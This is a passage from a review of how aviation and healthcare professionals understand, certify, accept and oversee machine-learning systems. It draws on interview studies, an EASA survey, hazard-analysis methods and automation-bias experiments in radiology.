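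The National Academies report describes the field at the end of 2024, and its account of the two cultures is the committee's judgement, not a survey of either profession. Models have become much more capable since then, but the New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, argues that real-world reliability has not improved along with benchmark scores. The institute cites the National Academies report in support, so the two sources are not fully independent.

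### What aviation experts believe

Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten experts in aviation safety, AI or both for *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*. Three were avionics engineers, three were software engineers and four were human-factors specialists. They averaged 22 years in aviation, and eight worked in Europe. The interviews covered what has made aviation safe and how AI might require that to change.

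Several of the experts thought certification would need a radical review. One said that a system certified today stays the same for ten years, but with machine learning "what you are certifying is maybe different five years after". Another saw a paradox in certifying a system whose behaviour is meant to evolve.

These remarks would be true of a system that learns in service, and the experts may have been thinking of future systems. But Hayes and Skogstad report that Europe and the United States did not allow machine learning during flight. Any AI software on an aircraft had to be fixed, and new data could enter it only through further development and recertification. Anyone who applied the experts' remarks to fixed software would be guarding against the wrong problem.

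Another expert said that machine learning cannot retain special cases. People learn regular verbs by a rule and memorise the irregular ones, the expert said, whereas machine-learning systems "just generalize everything into rules". Language models conjugate irregular verbs correctly, so the example refutes the claim. The underlying worry is still sound, because most flight data come from normal operations. A model may therefore have few emergencies to learn from, and training can favour common cases over rare ones.

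The same expert compared a machine-learning component to a light bulb or a screw, which engineers can use safely if they know how often it fails. The comparison is useful because it replaces the demand for perfection with a demand for known performance. But bulbs of the same type burn out at different times, while identical copies of a model generally fail on the same input. If an airline installed a second copy as a backup, it would be protected if the first computer broke, but it would have almost no protection against the model giving a wrong answer.

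One expert described pilots who, against instructions, use uncertified systems as their main source of information because these are more attractive than the certified ones. If this is common, a rule that keeps AI out of safety-critical systems provides less protection than it appears to. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common it is, or how many certifiers hold any of these beliefs.

### What hospitals and government agencies leave out

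For *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people in 2019: four patients, 13 staff at an English hospital, five technology developers and four regulators. They discussed a hypothetical AI pump that would adjust an intensive-care patient's insulin by itself.

Developers and regulators broadly agreed that existing safety practice was a good starting point. One participant estimated that about 80 percent of medical device practice would apply equally to AI and that new standards would need to cover the rest. Participants saw gaps in the quality of training data and in software that changes over time, and these could account for most of the new danger even if the estimate is right.

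Hospital staff raised problems that a general standard might not cover. One asked what the pump would do if a patient's blood sugar stayed high at the maximum planned dose, and when it would detect a problem. The same person said that steroids, adrenaline, feeding and the sugar solution in other drugs could affect the right dose. A developer could turn each of these into a test case, but only after someone who knew intensive care had mentioned it.

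Some participants expected AI to make accidents easier to investigate, because software can record everything it does. One aviation expert thought the opposite, saying it is almost impossible to trace an undesirable outcome back to what should be changed. Both can be right, because a log may record exactly what a drug pump measured and delivered without explaining why the model produced that dose.

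These interviews are now dated. In 2019 the participants were imagining a product, but the National Academies committee says that machine learning that advises clinicians on images and diagnoses is common. The European Union has also passed its AI Act, which directs the regulators of individual sectors to deal with AI's risks.

*Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 12 people from ten Dutch government organisations, including data scientists, managers and supervisors. It compares their accounts with the engineer Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents, which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its staff and rules. Accidents can happen when every component works as designed but the components interact badly. To keep a system safe, whoever controls it needs a clear goal, the power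 to act, a way to observe the system's state and an accurate model of how it behaves.

The professionals named many risks that fit this theory, such as unclear responsibility, fear of admitting mistakes, biased data, and staff who check a model's output without knowing enough to do so. Delfos and colleagues identified four subjects that were missing or received too little emphasis:

- explicit statements of which accidents to prevent and what the system must never do, like the rule that a train cannot move with a door open
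- designs that deal with causes outside the software, such as the practices that made the data biased in the first place
- a structure showing who controls whom, from lawmakers down to the person using the system
- the tendency of systems to drift towards higher risk as pressure to save money grows and people forget why a safeguard exists

The omissions suggest that the interviewees may not have known about these four subjects, but do not prove it, because the interviewers asked only broadly about "the risks." One professional came close to describing drift by asking, "It has been working for years, so why should I criticize?" The interviewees' work also included tasks such as fraud detection, where a mistake can ruin someone's finances but is unlikely to cause a crash. It is unknown whether hospital or aviation engineers would leave out the same subjects.

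### Hazard analysis for people who build models

Safety engineers could teach their methods to developers who lack these ideas. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports how 30 practitioners from six companies first reacted when introduced to two of these methods.

In failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, engineers list what each part of a system must do and how it could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how easily it could escape detection, then multiply the scores. A failure that scores 9, 3 and 8 gets 216 and takes priority over one that scores 5, 6 and 2, which gets 60. (Rismani and colleagues describe the detection scale the other way round, which would make easily detected failures look riskier.)

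System theoretic process analysis, or STPA, comes from Leveson's theory. Engineers using it draw the people and machines that control a process and the instructions and feedback that pass between them. They then ask how it could be unsafe if a person or machine takes each action wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all.

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the Sepsis Watch software might list a missing laboratory result or a score that is too low. It could easily overlook the physicians who mistook a red card for a description of the patient's present condition, because no component had failed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) makes this problem easier to find because analysts also examine how physicians might misread the software's feedback.

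The practitioners thought both methods could bring useful structure to their work, but Rismani and colleagues also found serious obstacles to using them in a fast-moving industry. Martelaro and colleagues were more pessimistic in an earlier study with eight participants. They concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning, and that practitioners lacked incentives and underestimated the work involved.

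Neither result shows whether hazard analysis makes a model safer. The 30 practitioners imagined how they might use the methods rather than reporting hazards they had found. All of them specialised in social and ethical risks, such as discrimination, and only two were engineers. The interviews took place in mid-2022, before chatbots came into wide use. Standards bodies have since begun to address AI, for example with a 2024 international technical report on AI in safety functions. But the National Academies committee notes that many safety standards still do not directly cover machine learning, and some explicitly forbid certain uses of it.

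### "It is frozen, so it is predictable"

An engineer who knows that a model no longer learns may conclude that it is deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) and therefore predictable. The first conclusion is often correct, although many text generators choose words partly at random, and some hardware introduces small rounding differences.

The second step does not follow, because a model in service rarely receives exactly the same input twice. A camera's next image of the same stop sign will differ in light, angle or dirt on the lens. Testing every possible input is impossible, since even a 20-by-20 grid of black and white squares has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10¹²⁰.

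A fitted model may also give different outputs for nearly identical inputs. The National Academies report includes an image of a school bus that AlexNet, a 2012 model, classified correctly. After researchers made changes too small for people to see, AlexNet classified it as an ostrich. This example shows that a deterministic model can be very hard to predict, though not how often current models make such errors by accident, since AlexNet is old and the changes were deliberate.

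Even when a model is frozen, its overall error rate rises if the patients change and the cases it handles badly become more common. The National Academies committee says this often happens when a hospital uses a system trained on data from a university hospital with very different patients.

Freezing a model is still valuable because the version in service is the one certifiers tested, and because investigators can rerun the same input after an accident and see which changes would have altered the output. This makes the evidence easier to interpret, but it does not remove the need to find out where the model fails.

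### "It is accurate, so it is safe"

High accuracy on held-out data is good evidence that a model will do well on similar cases, but weaker evidence that it is safe. The test data may include few dangerous cases, or may contain the same misleading clues as the training data. Accuracy normally counts a harmless error the same as a fatal one. The test also covers only the model, not the sensors, staff and procedures around it.

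A less accurate model can be part of a safer system. Suppose one robot stops whenever its vision system has low confidence, while another has a more accurate vision system but keeps moving when that system makes a mistake. The first robot may be safer for people nearby, though it gets less work done.

Testing the whole system for long enough would answer some of these objections, but the time required is enormous. The rule of three works for hours as well as cases, provided that failures occur at a constant average rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester needs *T* failure-free hours, where

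*T* ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours.

At about 8,766 hours a year, a single unit would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years, and ten thousand units running day and night would need about 34 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developer changed the model, the earlier hours would no longer count in full, because they came from a different version. Simulation can supply hours faster, but they count only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the real world, including conditions its designers did not anticipate.

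The same calculation applies to conventional software, since nobody tests a flight computer for 340,000 years either. Engineers rely partly on tracing its behaviour to requirements and inspecting its logic, which they largely cannot do with a learned component. Hayes and Skogstad also cite the researcher Downer, who attributes aviation's reliability to an immense number of flight hours on designs that change very little. If he is right, frequent updates themselves threaten reliability. One of the experts worried that new versions would arrive before anyone had assessed how the last one performed.

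### What certifiers use instead

In many industries, certifiers look beyond testing hours and require the developer to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Each claim in it needs evidence. A claim that a warehouse robot will not hit a worker might rest on tests of its camera, a separate sensor that cuts the power and a limit on its speed. A certifier can challenge each part, for example by asking whether dust could disable both the camera and the sensor. The UL 4600 standard sets out how to build safety cases for autonomous products.

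For the learned parts, the National Academies committee describes further methods, many still under research. Developers would divide the intended conditions of use into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in rain. They would set an accuracy target for each, stricter where an error would do more harm, so that good results on empty roads could not offset bad ones at crossings. A separate team would collect its own test data. Testers would also change irrelevant details, such as the background of a photograph, to check that the output stayed the same.

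The system would also need to detect unfamiliar inputs and conditions outside its intended use, and respond cautiously. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead could slow down until its camera has a better view. But the detectors are usually learned components too, and they also make errors. Developers can test the detectors only on unfamiliar objects they have thought of, and the committee acknowledges that nobody can check before deployment whether these represent the ones the system will encounter.

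Mathematical proof would avoid some of this uncertainty. Researchers can prove that certain small changes to an image will never alter a small network's answer. But the National Academies committee judged that these methods work only on networks orders of magnitude smaller than leading vision models. The methods also handle simple pixel changes better than changes such as snow, which are harder to define mathematically.

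Even after a system is approved, most safety standards require manufacturers to control versions, and to test and recertify the system when they change it. Some developers whom Sujan and colleagues interviewed wanted to agree in advance with regulators on minor changes that would not need new approval. This would let them correct known errors sooner, but someone would have to decide which changes count as minor, and a small change to a model's training can affect cases that nobody meant to alter.

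Regulators can also restrict a system to giving advice. In medicine, a practitioner usually remains responsible for the patient. The National Academies committee considers this arrangement generally inconsistent with safety-critical engineering, in which developers should show that a system is safe without counting on a person to intervene. A safety case that counts on a physician depends on the claim that they will notice a wrong output in time and act on their own judgement. This claim needs as much evidence as any claim about the software. A nurse interviewed about the insulin pump imagined a coroner's inquest after a pump had failed to deliver a drug, and asked, "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?"

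## How theories shape acceptance

Acceptance here means being willing to use a system or to see it introduced, which comes before relying on any particular output. A folk theory can affect acceptance, for example when a pilot refuses software because he thinks it cannot judge an unusual landing. Worries about blame, privacy or jobs can also affect it. Explaining the model may not settle these worries, since even a perfect explanation of how a pump works would not tell a nurse what to say at an inquest. Professionals evidently do not need an accurate theory to accept a system, since clinicians adopted the TREWS sepsis system while understanding it poorly.

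### What aviation professionals would accept

In a three-week survey that closed in January 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked aviation professionals to imagine eight uses of AI. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports the answers of 231 people. Most were men with more than ten years' experience, and 76 percent said they worked directly with AI systems. EASA sent the survey to its own AI community and shared it through digital channels, so people interested in AI were probably over-represented. The report does not give the numbers of pilots, controllers or mechanics. Each scenario assigned respondents a role, so an engineer may have answered as a pilot.

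Respondents rated each scenario from 1 to 7 for comfort (feeling relaxed about it), trust (believing it safe and reliable) and acceptance (agreeing to it). The last column shows the percentage who rated acceptance 3 or lower.

| Imagined situation | Comfort | Trust | Acceptance | Low acceptance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors track the workload of an airliner's only pilot | 4.22 | 3.86 | 4.47 | 35 |
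| Software abandons a landing by itself | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.27 | 34 |
| A drone and software inspect an airframe | 4.63 | 4.19 | 4.28 | 35 |
| Software assigns airport gates | 5.17 | 4.67 | 4.82 | 24 |
| Software plans crew rosters from personal data | 4.82 | 4.68 | 4.20 | 38 |
| Software listens for misunderstandings on the radio | 4.89 | 4.11 | 4.30 | 29 |
| Controllers must take over after an AI system fails | 3.52 | 3.69 | 3.65 | 49 |
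| An AI controller works with a human one | 4.78 | 4.59 | 4.78 | 20 |

The average rating was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, which EASA (2025) called "cautious optimism". The midpoint of that scale is 4, not 3.5 as Berlenga gives it, so the average is only slightly better than neutral.

According to the survey report, two thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario, but the actual count was 171 of 231, or 74 percent. This figure probably includes some people who did not reject any use of AI. In the scenario about a failed system, the acceptance question asked whether respondents were ready to work without it. A low answer there reflects doubt about one's own skills, in line with the pilots' schema that "skills erode", but may also come from a respondent who has never controlled air traffic.

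Refusals were also concentrated among certain people. If refusals in different scenarios had been unrelated, about 93 percent of respondents would have given at least one low rating. Some respondents may dislike AI in general or may tend to choose low numbers on questionnaires.

The trust scores are hard to compare because the question differed between technologies. For the automatic go-around (abandoning a landing and climbing away), respondents rated whether the software's decisions had a sound basis, and the average was 4.50. For the sensors and the radio software, they rated whether personal data would stay private, and the averages were 3.86 and 4.11. Respondents may have had less confidence in whoever would hold the data than in the software.

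### What the refusals rest on

The survey asked people who gave a low acceptance rating what would change their minds and whether they had other ethical concerns. Berlenga divided their answers into 2,395 comments. About 30 percent concerned the AI systems, 28 percent their effects on people, 11 percent data and 6 percent aviation safety. These are percentages of comments, not respondents, and one person could make several comments. The 64 people who refused the sensors made 580, about nine each. The category for AI systems combines beliefs about how well the software performs with requests for human oversight, which a person could make whatever they believed about the software.

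Data protection was the main objection to the roster software. Respondents' comfort with having a fully automated system plan their rosters averaged 4.82, but their acceptance of the system analysing their family life, habits and free time averaged 4.20. Many seem to have objected more to the data it would need than to the automation. One respondent predicted that pilots would reject the sensors as soon as they knew their employer could use the data against them. Teaching pilots about machine learning would not change this objection, because it rests on a theory about employers.

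Concern about jobs is harder to isolate because, in the sensor scenario, the airline has already removed the second pilot, and an AI system on the ground assists the remaining one. Someone who refused the sensors may have had no objection to them in a cockpit with two pilots. Forty comments were about effects on respondents' careers, and one person expected managers to use the technology as an excuse to cut costs.

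Accountability mattered most in the maintenance scenario. Software marks each part of an aircraft's structure green, amber or red, and an engineer must then certify that the aircraft is fit to fly. The structure is made of a new material that existing inspection methods cannot assess, so the engineer has no established way to check a green result. Forty-seven of the 283 comments were about who would be responsible. One respondent imagined an accident caused by a crack the software had missed and asked, "my signature is still there so would I be charged with neglect?"

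Beliefs about how AI works are easiest to see in the go-around scenario. The software has learned from earlier flights when a go-around is likely. If its estimate approaches a threshold, it sounds a warning and starts the manoeuvre, which the pilot can override. One respondent argued that the software would cause more go-arounds because it cannot take into account the good reasons a pilot may have for continuing the approach.

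That prediction can be tested. Suppose 100 of 10,000 approaches need a go-around, and the software catches 95 of them but also interrupts 1 percent of the other 9,900. It would start 99 unnecessary go-arounds along with the 95 necessary ones. A manufacturer could answer this objection with evidence of a much lower false-alarm rate. But even in this scenario, 35 comments were about accountability, and only 10 said that landing involves more than the software's criteria.

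### A model that "thinks the same way as a Screener"

Survey respondents judged systems they had only read about. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched five psychologists use a working prototype. The psychologists belonged to a nine-person team that screens applicants to a Danish online clinic treating depression, phobias and panic disorder. The model combines applicants' questionnaire answers into scores resembling those the psychologists already use, then estimates which of four treatments would suit each applicant best. The psychologists tried it on invented patients and described their thoughts as they worked.

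Kelly and colleagues found that trust developed in stages. The psychologists started out hoping the model would save time, then tried to make sense of it by comparing its explanations with their own reasoning. One invented patient was afraid of bridges but had low scores on all the questionnaires. The model's explanation highlighted his answer that he had a phobia, which several psychologists had overlooked.

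The psychologists then considered the risks. The model repeats each prediction 100 times with a random 5 percent of its units switched off, and the screen shows how widely the results vary. The psychologists wanted to look more carefully at cases where the results for different treatments overlapped. They also worried that the model could not read what applicants had written in their own words, which might reveal a risk of suicide.

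Finally, they would let the system send clear cases to an interview if it took suicide risk into account, but they did not want it to reject applicants or make diagnoses.

One psychologist said the model "thinks the same way as a Screener does" but not like a clinician. This fairly describes how the model uses questionnaire scores, but it could encourage too much trust. The developers trained the model on treatment choices made by the clinic's own psychologists, so its output should often match their choices, even where they are habitually wrong. Another psychologist trusted the model more because "I agree with it, or it agrees with me", then wondered whether psychologist and model might both be mistaken.

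The model also has to divide all of its probability among the four treatments, even when none is suitable. An applicant who should not be treated at the clinic could therefore look like a clear case. The psychologists' condition about suicide risk would catch some of these applicants but miss others whose problems the clinic does not treat.

The study is too small to show that clinicians generally go through these stages. The interviews moved from attitudes to using the prototype to discussing trust, and that order may have helped produce the sequence. Four of the five psychologists already used generative AI in their private lives. None saw accuracy figures for the model, so they judged it mostly by whether its reasoning looked familiar.

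### An X-ray tool that "overcalls"

*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with doctors who had used the tool with real patients. The tool labels each chest X-ray taken at a public clinic in Singapore as normal or abnormal. A radiologist reports on "abnormal" X-rays the same day and on "normal" ones by the next day. Doctors can act on a "normal" label immediately, and the clinic can recall the patient if the radiologist finds something that the tool and the doctor missed.

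Several of the 20 doctors' beliefs about the tool can be checked, including one doctor's view that it tended to "overcall", or report abnormalities that were not there. This was accurate. The clinic's team had lowered the score at which the tool labels an X-ray abnormal from 0.15 to 0.10 so that it would miss fewer problems. In an earlier test at this setting, it detected 93.2 percent of abnormal X-rays but correctly cleared only 71.7 percent of normal ones. Doctors who shared this view preferred to wait for a radiologist when the label was "abnormal", while many were glad to send patients home sooner when it was "normal".

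Another doctor had heard in a briefing that the tool's sensitivity (the share of abnormal X-rays it detects) was high, and felt reassured that a "normal" label was probably right. As with the sepsis alerts, the chance that a label is right also depends on how many patients have something wrong. The published figures imply that about half the X-rays in the test were abnormal, and 91.3 percent of the "normal" labels were correct. If only one X-ray in ten were abnormal, about 99 percent of the tool's "normal" labels would be correct. The doctor's conclusion was reasonable, but she could not have worked out from sensitivity alone how often a "normal" label would be wrong.

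Some doctors accepted the tool because of what they expected AI to become. One said innovations need "a take-off point somewhere", and another predicted that AI would eventually match radiologists and might surpass them. A third thought AI was unavoidable and that doctors who rejected it would be left behind. These expectations are reasonable given how fast AI is improving, but they are weaker reasons to act on a particular result from the current tool.

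Other doctors had little interest in the tool for reasons unrelated to how it works. One was content to wait an hour and a half for a radiologist's report, and another saw 40-odd patients a day but ordered only about two chest X-rays. Doctors who lacked confidence in reading X-rays often preferred to wait for the radiologist.

Acceptance also depended on whether the radiologists stayed involved. One doctor said it would be unfair to remove them, because the family doctor would then bear all the responsibility. A doctor could thus accept the tool in one workflow and refuse it in another, while believing it equally accurate in both.

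Kuang and colleagues interviewed only doctors who had used the tool at least once, so the study leaves out anyone who refused it completely. The interviewer was a family physician, and a member of the research team who oversaw the programme attended the first two sessions, so some participants may have held back criticism.

### From pilots' views to demands

Pilots can also refuse a technology collectively. ALPA's *Multiplying Engagement Pursuing Industry and Labor Partnerships to Achieve Shared Goals* (2026) describes "Safety Starts with 2", a campaign pilots' organisations launched in March 2023 against plans to reduce flight crews. They used advertisements, press conferences and lobbying to argue that an airliner's most important safety feature is two well-trained, well-rested pilots. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*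 similarly calls the pilot the irreplaceable "safety conscience" of air transport.

In their joint position, ECA and IFALPA base demands about AI on beliefs like these. They say a system should only offer options, which fits their belief that AI lacks human intuition. They also want the system to show its confidence in the options and leave the pilot to start any action.

Other demands would make sense even if AI had excellent intuition. The associations want pilots and other staff to give collective consent before anyone uses their working data to develop AI, and to be compensated if the resulting system makes money. They want sensors that track a pilot's eyes, heart or brain to be voluntary, and they don't want employers to use them for surveillance or punishment. They also want AI to have no more authority or liability than any other aircraft system. The paper warns that if responsibility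 is unclear, people may act to avoid blame instead of choosing the best outcome.

These demands match many of the survey respondents' reasons for refusing. But half of those who answered were willing to accept an automatic go-around, which ECA and IFALPA's rule would forbid because the software starts the manoeuvre itself. The two associations call themselves "the voice of the profession" but do not report a poll of their members. The survey cannot show whether most pilots agree with them, because it does not separate pilots from other respondents.

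The rule would still allow many uses that are less controversial. Pilots receive so many official notices before each flight that they can overlook an important one. Interviews with ten pilots for *Virtual flight deck crew assistance utilizing artificial intelligence methods to interpret NOTAMs* suggested that AI could make the notices easier to use.

### Which way the influence runs

The aviation survey and the two clinical studies do not establish that beliefs about AI cause people to accept or refuse it. The survey recorded both at the same time and asked for reasons only after people had refused, so some may have disliked an idea immediately and found a reason when asked. People who accepted a scenario did not have to explain why, so they may have held the same beliefs as those who refused. For example, a respondent could expect the go-around software to cause false alarms and still think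 it worth having.

Introducing a tool can also help create the belief that justifies using it. Some of the Singapore doctors treated the clinic's decision to introduce the tool as evidence that it worked. One found it more credible because "the whole institution has put weight behind it", and many assumed that somebody had tested it thoroughly. That assumption was partly correct, since the clinic had tested the tool locally and the national regulator had approved it, but doctors at a less careful clinic could wrongly assume the same.

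In the Danish study, one psychologist reported trusting the model more after using it for a while, and another said that disagreeing with one prediction did not reduce their trust. Kelly and colleagues suggest that people who were sceptical at first might have judged the same explanations more critically. An early decision to accept a system could therefore affect how a clinician interprets its later mistakes.

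A third possibility is that something else influences both belief and acceptance. One Singapore doctor described himself as resistant to change and also saw no need for the tool. A pilot who fears losing his job may be more inclined to believe AI is incompetent and to oppose it. Changing his belief about its competence might then have little effect on his opposition.

The "overcalling" theory seems to offer stronger evidence that beliefs affect acceptance. The doctors were cautious specifically about "abnormal" labels, whereas a general dislike of AI should have made them wary of "normal" labels too. But under the clinic's standard procedure, they were also supposed to wait for a radiologist when the label was "abnormal", so some may have just been following procedure.

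Experiments can separate these explanations by randomly varying what people see. In the experiment with parents and a chatbot, strange mistakes put off more parents than humanlike ones did. What people learn about a system's errors can therefore affect their willingness to use it. However, these parents were choosing a source of advice. Professionals who must follow procedures and answer for the outcome may react less strongly.

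### When refusal is right and acceptance is wrong

Some refusals are well founded, though developers and managers may treat them as misunderstandings to correct. Respondents who objected to the sensors because they wanted two pilots in the cockpit had a good argument. A 2025 research project for EASA examined flights in which one pilot would be alone at the controls for part of the time. It concluded that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that these flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further.

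This result does not prove that single-pilot flights are unsafe or justify refusing them under every future design. FLYER likewise reports the European Cockpit Association's view that the idea has stalled "for the time being". The result is also little evidence of whether the respondents understood AI, because a person can be right to refuse a system while holding a poor theory of how it works. For example, an engineer who thinks that AI has no intelligence at all is still right not to certify an airframe on the basis of a green light that nobody can check.

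Acceptance can be mistaken in the same way. In the survey, the AI controller that works with a human had the fewest refusals, although it would detect conflicts, choose solutions and instruct aircraft by itself. The go-around software had more refusals, although it would perform only one manoeuvre, which the pilot could override. The wording may have influenced the answers, because the acceptance question described the AI controller as "teaming with you", while the go-around question asked about software that would "automatically take over".

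In the scenario about a failed system, a cyberattack disabled similar software that had kept aircraft apart without help for years. Nearly half of respondents doubted they were ready to take over. Berlenga did not report whether the same people had accepted the AI controller. Acceptance by 58 percent does not show readiness, so an air traffic organisation would still have to find out whether its staff could keep aircraft apart when the software stopped working.

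## How theories shape checking and overriding

When software is running normally, as it usually is, a professional has to decide whether to follow each output, check it further or override it. A nurse who generally trusts a sepsis system still needs some idea of which alerts to doubt, and she bases it on her theory of when the system fails.

### The system's boundary and the user's

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes oversight as a repeated cycle. The system recommends an action for a case, the person accepts or overrides it, and the outcome shows whether that was a good choice. The cycle works better when the person's mental model closely matches the system's error boundary.

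In their notation, *x* is a case, *h*(*x*) is the system's answer and *x*′ is the part of the case that the person can see:

error boundary: *f*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) → true or false

mental model: *m*(*x*′) → true or false

When a person's mental model does not match the system's error boundary, the person either follows a wrong answer they expected to be right or rejects a right answer they expected to be wrong.

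In medicine, the doctor and the model may have different information about the same patient. The doctor may know that the patient has stopped taking his tablets, which the health record does not mention, while the model has processed trends in test results that the doctor has not had time to read. Errors that follow a regular pattern in the model's data can therefore look random to the doctor.

### What a good theory is worth

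Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases, of which 800 are common and 200 are unusual. It is right in 95 percent of the common cases and 60 percent of the unusual ones. The person overseeing it is right in 80 percent of each kind.

| When the person follows the system | Common cases right (of 800) | Unusual cases right (of 200) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in common cases | 760 | 160 | 92% |
| Always | 760 | 120 | 88% |
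| Never | 640 | 160 | 80% |
| Only in unusual cases | 640 | 120 | 76% |

The system and the person's skill are the same in every row, so the difference of 16 percentage points comes from the theory alone. Someone who believes the software is most useful for unusual cases, perhaps because it was trained on data from more patients than any doctor has seen, would do worse than someone with no software.

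Real overseers recognise unusual cases imperfectly. If a person overrides a share *q* of the unusual cases and, by mistake, a share *r* of the common ones, the percentage of right answers is

88 + 4*q* − 12*r*.

Unusual cases make up 20 percent of the total, and the person's judgement in them is 20 points better than the system's, so overriding the system in all of them adds 4 points overall. Common cases make up the other 80 percent, and her judgement in them is 15 points worse, so overriding all of them loses 12 points. If she overrides every unusual case and a third of the common ones, the gain and the loss cancel out. If she overrides more of the common ones than that, she would do better by always following the system.

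Overriding can also be unsafe, though people often discuss oversight as if it were automatically the safe choice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found that some clinicians accepted wrong recommendations, while others dismissed alerts or trusted the AI too little.

The example counts all errors equally, but a missed case of sepsis usually does more harm than an unnecessary blood test. It also assumes that seeing the system's answer does not affect the person's own judgement, and the experiments below give good reason to doubt this.

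Checking further is often better than following or overriding the system, but it takes time. Suppose a second test would make the final answer right in 98 percent of cases, and staff who otherwise follow the system can order only 200 tests. Using them all on the unusual cases would raise the number of right answers there from 120 to 196, a gain of 76. Using them on 200 common cases would raise it from 190 to 196, a gain of only six.

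### Learning where Marvin fails

Bansal and colleagues tested whether people can learn an error boundary from experience. Online workers played a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Workers could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that worked out the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average only when

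4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means that *p* must be above 80 percent. The workers had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

Workers improved with practice on average. For one worker, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those separately. She later made another mistake on a small red circle before she began to act as though Marvin was wrong about all small circles. Most of her mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

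Workers did better when one combination of features described Marvin's errors than when it took two combinations, such as "red and square" or "small and round". They generally did worse when each object had more visible features. They had the most trouble when the errors were irregular. In one version, Marvin was wrong about 85 percent of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15 percent of the others, and the share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to half. This version is the closest to a hospital, because clinical models make errors both inside and outside any simple pattern.

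The game was also easier than hospital work. Workers saw the result of every choice immediately, and the button never gave a wrong answer. A nurse may wait days for an outcome, and may never learn what happened to a patient who moved to another hospital. Her knowledge of the boundary can also go out of date when the developer updates the system. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which probably made learning look better than it was.

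Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to recognise. In the example, a model that was right in only 94 percent of common cases would still give 91 percent accuracy overall when used by someone who could spot the unusual cases, compared with 88 percent for the more accurate model used by someone who could not.

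### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Experiments with professionals usually include deliberately wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. For each one, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

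| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists correctly rated only about two of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, and even very experienced ones rated only five or six correctly. The least experienced were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

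The ten correct suggestions at the start probably encouraged the theory that the system was reliable. They were weak evidence for it, since ten successes in a row are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an error rate of up to 26 percent. The system's error rate on the next 40 mammograms was 30 percent.

The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not with reading unaided, so part of the gap may reflect help from the right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the percentages to practice, because the system was simulated.

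Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham studied mammogram reading with a commercial AI product. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it, while cameras tracked their eyes, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports that the readers worked in England's national screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience.

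The software missed cancer in 14 of the 60 test cases. In those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the software. They also looked at these images slightly less intently, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47.

In another 14 cases, the software marked something suspicious although there was no cancer. The proportion that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 percent, whereas simply obeying the marks would have led to more false alarms. The readers seem to have judged each mark for themselves while treating unmarked tissue as probably clear. This theory is partly accurate, but its weakness is especially serious in screening, because no mark prompts readers to look more closely at a cancer the software has missed.

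That account of the readers' thinking is an inference, since the published results cover only what they decided and where they looked. The researchers called the work a pilot study. All the readers first worked unaided, and the test set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, so the earlier results do not mean that the software harms patients overall. With AI, the radiologists looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the software marks the right areas, but they could miss a cancer that it leaves unmarked.

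Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the software misses a cancer. If it missed 10 percent of cancers and the readers' sensitivity for those fell by 32 points, the readers would miss about three more cancers in every 100. Their sensitivity for the other 90 percent would have to rise by about 3.6 points to make up for it.

### Trained physicians and a language model

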